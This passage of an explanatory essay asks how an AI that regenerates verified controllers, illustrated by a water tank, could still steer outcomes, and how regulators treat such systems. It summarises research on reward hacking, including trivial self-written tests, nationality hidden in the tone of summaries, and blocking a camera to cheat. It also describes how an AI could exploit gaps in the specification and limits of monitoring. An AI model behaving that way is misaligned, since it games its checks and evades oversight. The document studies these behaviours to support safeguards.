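**Reviewing exceptions.** DORA advises teams to flag high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny. For the tank, a program could install routine releases and call an engineer when the model or the limit changes, or when the new controller behaves very differently from the old one. People seem able to work this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps than others but interrupt it more often.

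The weak point is the program that decides what counts as an exception. An AI could shorten the model's longest flood by a minute a night, or let the tank's peak level rise by 1 cm per release, without ever being flagged. The program should therefore compare each release with the last version a person approved. Exceptions also come in clusters. The tank may need only 88 full reviews a year, but if 20 come on one stormy day, that day brings 160 hours of work. The backup controller then has to run the tank until the engineers catch up.

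**Sampling.** Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing a small number of contributions to AI research, chosen partly at random, by questioning the people responsible rather than reviewing the code. Those people have to explain, without AI help, what their work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. If they can't, they must pause the work and any release that depends on it until they can. For the tank, an auditor might ask the engineer who approved the flood limit where the 60 minutes came from, with too little notice for the engineer to look it up.

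If a share f of all releases is bad and the audits catch every bad release they look at, the chance of finding at least one in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 25 per cent, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a bad release, so a small sample can reveal that a whole team has stopped understanding its work. Sampling is nearly useless against rare errors. If one release in 10,000 is bad, as in the earlier example, the same confidence takes about 46,000 audits, more than five years of hourly releases. An audit after installation also comes too late to protect the tank. The prospect of an audit can make people more careful beforehand, if the 1996 finding on accountability carries over. Bodkin and colleagues expect that it will, but no trial has tested their proposal yet.

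People can instead review and approve a verified envelope once, before the plant starts. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built a controller with such an envelope to avoid collisions between aircraft. It chooses from a finite list of manoeuvres, each with a range of permitted values, and the proofs cover every sequence it may fly. It can change its objectives in flight without a new proof. It can also serve as the backup in a Simplex arrangement, where it waits to act until the last moment a safe manoeuvre still exists.

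An engineer can read such a list on the ground, along with the assumptions about what other aircraft might do. One assumption is the pilot's reaction time, modelled as an interval in which the aircraft may do anything within a stated range. If an assumption fails, the controller picks the manoeuvre that comes closest to meeting the safety requirement. The guarantee is then weaker, but the controller can still quantify it. A water company could treat review time in the same way and require a proof that the backup keeps the tank safe for as long as a review takes.

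The reviewers then have as much time as the verifier, and nobody has to keep up with the AI afterwards, but they approve programs that they will never see individually. The time saved also depends on how long the world model lasts. Suppose reviewing an envelope takes 200 hours, as long as 25 full reviews of single releases. If the river's limit changes every month, envelope reviews take 2,400 hours a year, not much less than reading every daily release. If it changes once in five years, they average 40 hours a year, however often the AI replaces the program.

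## What an AI can influence through a series of verified controllers

An owner who approves a verified envelope lets the AI install programs that no person will read. All of them keep the water below 5 m, but they differ in other ways, and the AI chooses among them. If the AI also sees the effects of its last choice, it can react to the plant again, which offline verification was supposed to prevent.

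### How much choice the verifier leaves

Some controllers run the tank's pump at full speed whenever the level is at or above a threshold. Any threshold between 4.2 m and 4.9 m passes the verifier, which leaves about 1,000 choices in steps of 0.7 mm. Choosing one of them carries about 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. In steps of 10 cm there are only eight thresholds, so the choice carries 3 bits.

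| Releases | Bits a year, 1,000 options | Bits a year, 8 options |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10 | 3 |
| Daily | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| Hourly | 87,000 | 26,000 |

The choice between two controllers with valid proofs can matter if the world model is wrong. Suppose the river brings 3 m³ per minute, the model's maximum is 2, and only the pump is running. The level rises 5 cm per minute, so a tank at one controller's threshold of 4.9 m reaches the limit in 2 minutes, while a tank at the other's threshold of 4.2 m takes 16.

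The 87,000 bits are an upper bound on the AI's influence and are not evidence of intent. Most of them make no noticeable difference, since nobody could tell apart two tanks whose thresholds differ by 0.7 mm. A single program of 11 kilobytes, or about 300 lines, can carry 87,000 bits, so a year of hourly releases and one long program can have the same total.

Regeneration lets an AI base each controller on the result of the last. Suppose water seeps into a neighbour's cellar once the tank passes a certain level, which nobody has measured, and the neighbour complains the same day. The AI has to store as much water as possible without causing complaints. If it can release only one controller, it has to guess among 1,000 thresholds. If it can release one a day, it can start with the middle threshold, go up after a day without complaints and down after a complaint, and find the right one in ten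 releases. Every controller has a valid proof, even though the AI is experimenting on a neighbour whom the specification does not mention.

### The argument for concern

Four premises together support the worry that an AI could steer events through verified controllers:

1. Several controllers pass the verifier, and the AI chooses among them.
2. The AI learns something about what its earlier choices did.
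3. The specification or the world model leaves out something that matters.
4. Something makes the AI's choices serve an aim that spans several releases.

The operator could limit the AI's choice by asking for the cheapest safe controller instead of any safe one, since usually only one controller is the cheapest. But the verifier checks only safety. For the tank, a program could compute the cheapest controller and compare it with the AI's. Nobody can do that for a plant with hundreds of variables, so the operator has to accept whatever the AI presents as cheapest.

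**Feedback.** Giving the AI the new world model but withholding the plant's records helps, but the model is based on those records. If earlier controllers ran the pump hard and wore it down, the AI can infer the wear from the new figure for the pump's capacity. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) uses the term "endogenous drift" for changes like this, caused by a system's own earlier decisions. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) identifies two things that each cycle of a self-improving system passes to the next, the updated AI and the longer history. The pump's wear remains even if an operator freezes the AI and deletes the history.

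**Omissions.** The AI can cause harm only through something that the specification or the world model omits. If the model is accurate and the handovers are safe, the tank cannot overflow, whatever the AI is trying to do. Once engineers know of an omission, they can repair it, for instance by adding the neighbour's cellar to the specification.

People can only add requirements they have thought of. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider letting an AI act freely inside a safe envelope, for example when it manages a data centre's workload. They think this works only in fairly well-understood environments, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about any given outcome. A water tank probably qualifies, but a power grid probably doesn't, because its controllers affect prices and the behaviour of millions of customers.

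### Where an aim across releases could come from

The premise that the AI has an aim is the most doubtful of the four, because nobody has to give it one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. It could instead consist of many services, including one that develops new services, and agents would be one kind of product among others. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time, in contrast to an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

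Writing one controller for the tank is clearly a service in this sense, but a series of releases has no fixed end. Drexler says a system of services is not equivalent to one agent maximising a single goal. This is right in general, because doing bounded tasks one after another does not create a plan. He also lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. For the tank, the question is whether anything links one release to the next.

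*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect no link between successive controllers by default. It argues that training will rarely produce, by accident, a system that causes harms requiring many coordinated errors. Suppose a harm requires 20 particular thresholds in a row, each chosen from eight options. An AI choosing at random would produce that sequence about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so an AI that produced it reliably would need some signal to guide it.

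Bengio and colleagues' formal result bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous system by the product of two numbers, the largest share of dangerous systems among all those that perform equally well in training and how much training can raise that share. They argue that both are small but do not measure either. The result also concerns a single predictor, which answers questions and has no goals, and it does not cover uncoordinated mistakes. Some harms to the tank need no coordination. For example, an AI with a slight preference for high thresholds would keep the tank fuller than it should be every day.

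### Short-sighted learners that change their own inputs

Selection can supply the missing signal, even if the people doing the selecting don't intend it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using learning programs meant to maximize only immediate reward. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that always defects loses half a point per round, while one that always cooperates breaks even. Since training rewards only the current round, the program should learn to defect.

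Krueger and colleagues found that programs trained on their own almost never learned to cooperate with their future selves. The researchers then trained whole populations and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same, but the selection step favoured programs whose earlier moves had left them in a good position.

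This can happen to the tank. Suppose a water company has 20 tanks, each with its own variant of the AI, which installs a new controller every hour. At midnight the company compares how much electricity each tank has used since 11 pm and replaces the four worst variants with copies of the four best. Water flows into each tank at 1 m³ per minute. One variant's 10 pm controller happens to pump its tank down from 4 m to 1 m, so its 11 pm controller can leave the pump off while the water rises back to 4 m. That tank uses no electricity in the hour the company measures, so the company copies the variant, even though it has saved no electricity over the day. Both controllers are safe, and none of the variants planned this.

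Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, which is closer to the cases people worry about. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever topics the service showed them, and stayed or left depending on how much they liked it. With selection, the programs predicted clicks more accurately, and did so sooner. They also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The effect appeared only among programs with an accuracy above 60 per cent. The simulation was designed to make users change, so the experiment is good evidence that selection can strengthen such an effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real systems.

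The proposed remedy was context swapping, which rotates the programs among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier moves. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though it still reached 20 per cent in some small populations. It did not work well in the news simulation. A company could rotate its AI variants among the 20 tanks in the same way, so that if one variant empties a tank at 10 pm, a different one gets the credit at 11.

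Stopping the selection is simpler. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what happened after deployment, including the choice of which trained version to keep. That rule would end the company's midnight comparison, which provides its most direct evidence about which variant writes good controllers. The company would have to compare the variants on a fixed set of old records instead.

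### A fixed list and a fixed selection rule

Most research on limiting an AI's influence through its outputs is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, an oracle intelligent enough to talk people into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe, in the extreme case just yes or no.

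Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that messages people would trust individually can be dangerous in combination, and this applies to controllers too. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. If nobody can check one half before the other arrives, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that split into parts people can check one at a time. Drexler, however, considers collusion among oracles fragile and easy to disrupt.

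The proofs for a list of verified controllers still guarantee the specification when the controllers run in any sequence, which is an advantage over a list of answers. But a sequence can have effects outside the specification that no single controller has. For example, one day at 4.9 m may leave the neighbour's cellar dry, while thirty days in a row may soak the wall.

Shortening the list from 1,000 thresholds to eight cuts the AI's choice from 10 bits to 3. If the operator always rounds the ideal threshold down to the next one on the list, the tank loses at most 10 cm of depth, or 2 m³ of stored water. If a simple program picks from the list by a fixed rule, as in the fixed library described earlier, the AI has no choice left. However, the list covers only what somebody foresaw. In Arya and colleagues' hand-chosen map sequences, a fixed library would have left the robot waiting in about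 15 per cent of runs.

A rule that the program must pick the best-scoring candidate restricts the AI much less if the AI writes new candidates each time, because the AI still decides what is in the batch. The AI could also influence an engineer who reads a candidate before approving it, by putting persuasive comments in the code. Deleting the comments doesn't reduce the controller's performance, but it makes the code harder to review.

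### Less data and no memory

The AI can't react to information it never receives. If it received only the inflow limit, the pump's capacity and the limit on the water level for the tank, it wouldn't learn about the neighbour's complaints or see the readings that show the level sensor sticking in frost. Somebody else would have to notice the sticking and add it to the model.

Forecasts need more care because the AI's controllers can make them come true. Suppose the AI also predicts when the pump will fail and is rewarded in training for accuracy. It could predict a failure this month and then write a controller that switches the pump on and off every second, which the verifier would accept. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the general problem that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may choose a self-fulfilling one.

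Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally and at random, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. If F is the quantity in question and o is the answer, a suitable score is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Since only unread answers are scored, the best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this in a causal diagram and finds that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world no longer affects its reward.

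This makes published predictions less accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which depended partly on the published prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without any prediction made 7.8 when the network's prediction of 6 was published.

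The tank's operator could leave the old controller running in one randomly chosen week out of ten and score the AI's forecast of pump wear only on those weeks. The AI would then learn from a tenth of the data, and the tank would spend a tenth of its time with an older controller.

Resetting the AI after each release removes a different route of influence, through what it retains from earlier releases. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) compares systems that reset after each task with systems that retain what they learn. Frequent resets stop errors from spreading, but less frequent resets let the system reuse more of its experience. In the regeneration cycle, a reset AI has to start its search from scratch, and it cannot use the old controller and certificate as a first guess if it is not allowed to see them.

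A reset does not rule out coordination, either. The variant that empties the tank at 10 pm and leaves the pump off at 11 needs only a clock and the current water level, not memory. Two copies of one AI can each do their part of the pattern without communicating, because they respond to the same situation in the same way. If the AI sees the previous program, it could also read notes that an earlier copy left there, for instance in variable names.

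### Scoring each release on its own

Farquhar and colleagues address the aim itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries sequences of actions, and training strengthens those that lead to a high total reward. The program can therefore learn early steps that are useful only because they corrupt the evaluation of later ones. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the method in the paper, trains each step only on its own reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without looking at what happened afterwards. The AI then learns long-term plans only as far as the overseer expects them to work.

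Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for poor code. With MONA, it earned lower rewards, but its code did better on thorough tests it had not written.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model never named the nationality but revealed it through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. After training with MONA, the model did not reveal the nationality, and its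 decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

The hidden signal came back when Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the decision and used the outcome, instead of the overseer's estimate, as approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen one. For the tank, freezing the AI that writes later controllers would not prevent this if the score of today's release still depended on how those controllers performed. An operator would have to score each release on the verifier's result and an engineer's estimate of its usefulness, without using the following week's readings.

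Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has limits. It removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI has no long-term aims from other sources, and it doesn't address cheating within a single step. Two of the three settings had only two steps, and the third was a small grid, so the evidence is stronger for the mechanism than for its use in a large system.

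An AI trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder, and an overseer would not have approved it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

A later experiment suggests that the loss in performance also depends on the quality of the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the small grid, where a program should push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. In the original researchers' released data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases. MONA with a perfect overseer led to none, and the program did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. When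 Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples, the best version also never cheated, but it did the task in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

Heath points out that a program that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His training runs also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most of them only once. Longer training might recover the performance or bring back the cheating.

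For the tank, the overseer would be an engineer, who can easily judge a threshold but may miss the value of an unusual pumping pattern that halves the wear on the pump. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate. A controller that runs for a year is a single step, so MONA does not constrain what it does during that year. A controller that runs for an hour is much easier to judge, but an engineer who spent only five minutes on each one would spend 730 hours a year on a single tank.

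## How regulators treat controllers that change after approval

An engineer's signature may not be enough to put a new controller on the pump, because many safety-critical systems also need a formal assessment under a law or a safety standard. An assessor normally examines one version. The rules can prohibit changes to the approved system, require a new assessment for each change, or let an assessor approve a limited range of changes in advance.

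Suppose the tank supplies a town with drinking water, and the AI writes, verifies and installs a new controller every night. Some nights it only changes the threshold for full pump speed, say from 4.5 m to 4.3 m. Other nights it installs a different program that also opens the second outlet to handle bigger floods.

### Freezing the approved system

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, separates "learned" from "learning" AI in its roadmap for AI safety assurance, and wants a different method for each. Learned AI is static because its training ended before it went into service, while learning AI keeps changing in operation. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that learned AI can be assured during design and validation. Engineers can't finish assuring learning AI at that stage, because its later versions don't exist yet.

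The European aviation agency, EASA, has focused its guidance on models that stop learning before approval. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a second issue of that guidance from March 2024, plans for a third, and a rulemaking task on trustworthy AI, all part of a phase of work that runs until 2027.

Each night's controller for the tank is static in the FAA's sense, because it does not change before the next release. It is also a short program, which is easier to assure than a trained neural network. Over a month, however, the nightly replacements make the tank's control system behave like one that learns. A regulator who applied the FAA's distinction between static and learning systems only to the installed program would see thirty static systems, each needing its own assurance.

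For pumps, the more relevant text is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. A SIL 2 function that has to act only occasionally may fail at most once in 100 demands. The standard's software part, IEC 61508-3, rates design techniques for each level, and two of them resemble regeneration:

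- AI fault correction, in which software works out for itself how to respond to a fault.
- Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system moves its functions to the remaining hardware after part of it fails.

The 2010 edition, which is still current, rates both "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. At SIL 1 it makes no recommendation for or against either, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* notes for AI.

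It is less clear how strong this advice is. Lundteigen says in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian university NTNU, that the 2010 edition of the standard does not permit AI. But the text also says that engineers may use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it, so the advice is closer to a strong presumption against AI than to a ban.

Lundteigen gives this advice because an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, nobody can review its code in the usual way, people can't fully understand it, and its behaviour may be unpredictable. All four reasons apply to the AI that wrote the tank's controller, but none applies to the installed controller, which has an explicit specification and a few readable lines of code.

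The standard does have rules for that AI, because IEC (2010) extends the software part to the tools that engineers use to develop a safety system. It distinguishes offline support tools, such as compilers, which cannot directly influence the safety system while the system runs, from online support tools, which can and are therefore treated as part of the safety system.

An AI that writes one controller and hands it to an engineer is an offline tool, but one that installs a new program on the running pump every night looks much more like an online tool. The advice against AI fault correction would then apply to the AI as well as to the controllers it writes. This distinction is the closest any of these texts comes to addressing whether the AI is back in the control loop. The definitions do not mention a tool whose output reaches a running plant only after a person approves it, but such a tool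 has no direct influence on the plant, so it seems better classed as offline.

Freezing also keeps the evidence from operation valid. One route in the standard lets manufacturers justify hardware by its field record. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification company Exida that this takes 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A company with 100 tanks would need 34 years to accumulate that many. Lundteigen adds that software upgrades can invalidate the data, so nightly releases might restart the count every day.

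Engineers can also freeze only the backup controller and treat it as a safety function, while the AI keeps rewriting the main controller, as in the Simplex architecture. Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024), an adopted international report, recognises this arrangement, in which an ordinary safety function protects equipment under AI control. It separates this from using AI inside a safety function and using AI to design one.

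IEC registered the final draft of the software part of IEC 61508's third edition in June 2026, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027. According to a draft published by BSI, the British standards body, the first part will cover AI software of "class I", and "class II" only together with extra requirements from another document. Roughly, existing safety methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional ones, and nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. The tank's controller would probably belong to class I, because engineers can check all of it, but the language model that wrote it probably would not. According to IEC, the new edition also clarifies the requirements for formal methods, which could make it easier to get credit for a proof.

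### Assessing every change again

Chemical and oil companies already have a routine for changes to safety systems, called management of change. Lundteigen describes it as a systematic search for any reason not to make the change. It covers new logic, set-points and firmware. Even a changed set-point, such as moving the tank's threshold by 20 cm, may require engineers to revise the earlier risk assessment. The full independent assessment before start-up takes one or two people a few days to prepare, plus a day or two on site. If every nightly release needed one, reviewers would never catch up.

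Under Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with the same user. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, goes further and mentions any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

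This is less demanding than it sounds, because the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act lists safety components in the supply of water as a high-risk use, but it does not require an outside body to assess them. The tank's provider could therefore re-approve each controller on its own authority. The legal duty would mainly produce documents, and how useful they are would depend on how carefully someone completes them each night.

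The Act may not cover the tank's controller. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a three-line rule infers very little. A recital also excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. The tank's rule looks like one of those, except that a person didn't define it. The regeneration cycle fits the definition much more clearly, because it contains a language model that infers what to write.

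Whether the cycle counts as high-risk depends on what it can do. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes AI that serves only purposes such as performance optimisation from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A verified envelope can help a provider qualify for this exemption, though the law doesn't use the term. If the AI only chooses among the programs in the tank's verified envelope, which has a fixed line of code for high water, the provider has a good argument that no failure of the AI can cause an overflow. The argument fails if the AI can rewrite that line.

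The Omnibus also changed the dates and moved machinery out of the main part of the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including its category for "self-evolving" safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as water supply | 2 December 2027 |
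| AI Act duties for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

Systems already in service before these dates stay outside the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a program that an existing system writes for itself changes that system's design. If it does, a tank system that regenerates its controller nightly would lose the exemption on the first night. If the design is the regeneration cycle, the system could keep the exemption for years, even if every line of code on the pump's computer changed.

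### Machinery has its own definition

The pump on its own is machinery, and different rules apply to it. In principle, a manufacturer of machines with AI no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Article 43(4) no longer applies either. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add a list of the Act's requirements to the machinery rules, including risk management and monitoring after sale, but Article 43 is not on the list. This exemption covers AI that is high-risk as part of a product, so it is unclear which rules prevail for a pump controller that is also a safety component of the town's water supply.

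The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has its own definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(16). The change must be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, in a way that requires one of two remedies:

- new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or
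- additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

A software change alone will rarely meet this test. Suppose a new release assumes that floods last 15 minutes, but the river's floods last an hour. The risk of an overflow goes up, but the remedy is to reinstall the old program, which requires neither a guard nor a stronger wall. The release is therefore probably not a substantial modification, even though it is dangerous.

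The regulation's safety requirements are stricter about software than its definition is. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III prohibits changes to settings or rules, whether made by the machine or its operators, if they could lead to hazardous situations. This bans all changes except safe ones, and a proof is good evidence that a change is safe if the world model is right. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

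The manufacturer must enable a log of uploaded safety software versions, covering five years after each upload. For the tank, the log would hold about 1,800 programs with nightly releases, or about 44,000 with hourly ones. An investigator could at least use it to find which release was running during a flood.

### Whether a rewritten controller is "self-evolving"

The strictest category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with embedded systems of that kind. Both require assessment by an outside body, according to the European Parliament's summary, so whether the tank falls in this category matters to its owner.

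The regulation does not include "self-evolving" among its 38 defined terms. In a commentary for industry, Cristal Standards (2025) expects the term to cover more than many technologists would assume, but this opinion has no legal force. The regulation's text supports at least three readings for the tank.

The program installed on the pump's computer contains no machine learning and behaves the same way all day. If only the safety component counts, the program isn't self-evolving, however often somebody replaces it. Annex I refers to "safety components" and "embedded systems", which favours this reading, especially if the AI runs on a server hundreds of kilometres away.

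The machine as delivered includes the monitor, the AI and the verifier, and together they change the pump's behaviour without anyone requesting it. Because the AI is a product of machine learning, the machine evolves by means of machine learning. Annex III supports this reading because it refers to self-evolving "behaviour or logic", and the tank's logic is what changes. It also requires the manufacturer to assess hazards from the machine's intended evolution, which would make little sense if only the version on the day of sale counted.

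If an engineer approves each release, the tank is receiving software updates, as many machines do, rather than evolving by itself.

The first and second readings differ on where the system ends, and the purpose of the category helps somewhat in choosing between them. An outside assessment is most useful when a machine may later behave in ways that nobody examined before its sale. This applies as much to a pump that gets a new program every night as to a neural network that keeps training.

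A serious objection to the second reading is that it would cover too many machines. Engineers now use language models to write all kinds of software, including routine updates. If a machine counted as self-evolving whenever an AI wrote part of its next version, nearly every machine that gets software updates would soon qualify, and outside assessors would have no time for the cases that need them.

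A machine should probably count as self-evolving if new logic can take effect without a person's decision. Under that test, a yearly update that an engineer approves would not count, but automatic nightly regeneration of a safety function would. The legal text doesn't contain this test, so a manufacturer who relies on it takes a legal risk. Assigning all safety functions to the frozen backup controller is legally safer, because the self-evolving category covers only systems that ensure safety functions.

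The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn", but a language model with fixed weights learns nothing when it writes a new controller. Recital 128, however, explains the phrase as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which closely describes the regeneration cycle. It is still unclear how the concept of substantial modification applies to evolving systems, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) is an issue paper on that question.

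### Approving a range of changes in advance

The exception in Article 43(4) is a form of advance approval, comparable to a verified envelope. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it beforehand, covered it in the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3(23) probably has the same effect for a system that doesn't learn, because it covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

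For the tank, a provider could state in advance that the threshold may vary between 4.2 m and 4.9 m, and moving it to 4.3 m would then need no new assessment. Pre-determining "any program that passes the verifier" would be much harder, because the Act requires the changes themselves to be specified and that phrase specifies only the method of change. A provider might reply that the specification bounds all such programs, but the specification would not protect the neighbour's cellar.

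The most developed scheme of this kind comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates controllers such as software that adjusts an insulin pump to a patient's glucose readings. Since a December 2022 change in the law, it can authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA has cleared devices with such plans, including software that analyses medical images.

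The agency's final guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts for a plan. A plan for the tank might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Thresholds from 4.2 m to 4.9 m in steps of 10 cm, and use of the second outlet for inflows up to 3 m³ per minute |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, and what counts as a pass | Measure the inflow and the pump's capacity, run the verifier, check the water level at handover, and go back to the old controller if a test fails |
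| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | Electricity saved, less room for storm water, wear on the pump, and the effect of many high thresholds in a row |

The third part requires the manufacturer to consider combinations of changes, so the manufacturer could have identified the wet cellar if anyone had thought to include it.

The guidance allows a plan to include changes that software makes automatically, so it does not rule out frequent regeneration in principle. But it also recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Updates to eight thresholds would easily fit that description, but letting a language model write any program would not, even with a proof for each one. The plan would then describe a whole range of possible changes instead of specific ones.

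Advance approval is also limited to the range the plan describes. If the river starts bringing 3.5 m³ per minute, the plan above no longer covers the tank, and the owner needs a new decision from the regulator. The FDA aims to decide on ordinary device submissions within 90 days. If a water regulator took as long, and the backup wasted 1 m³ per minute in the meantime, the tank would lose about 130,000 m³. Owners therefore have a strong incentive to ask for a wide range at the start, and the wider the range, the more programs the AI can choose from that no regulator has seen.
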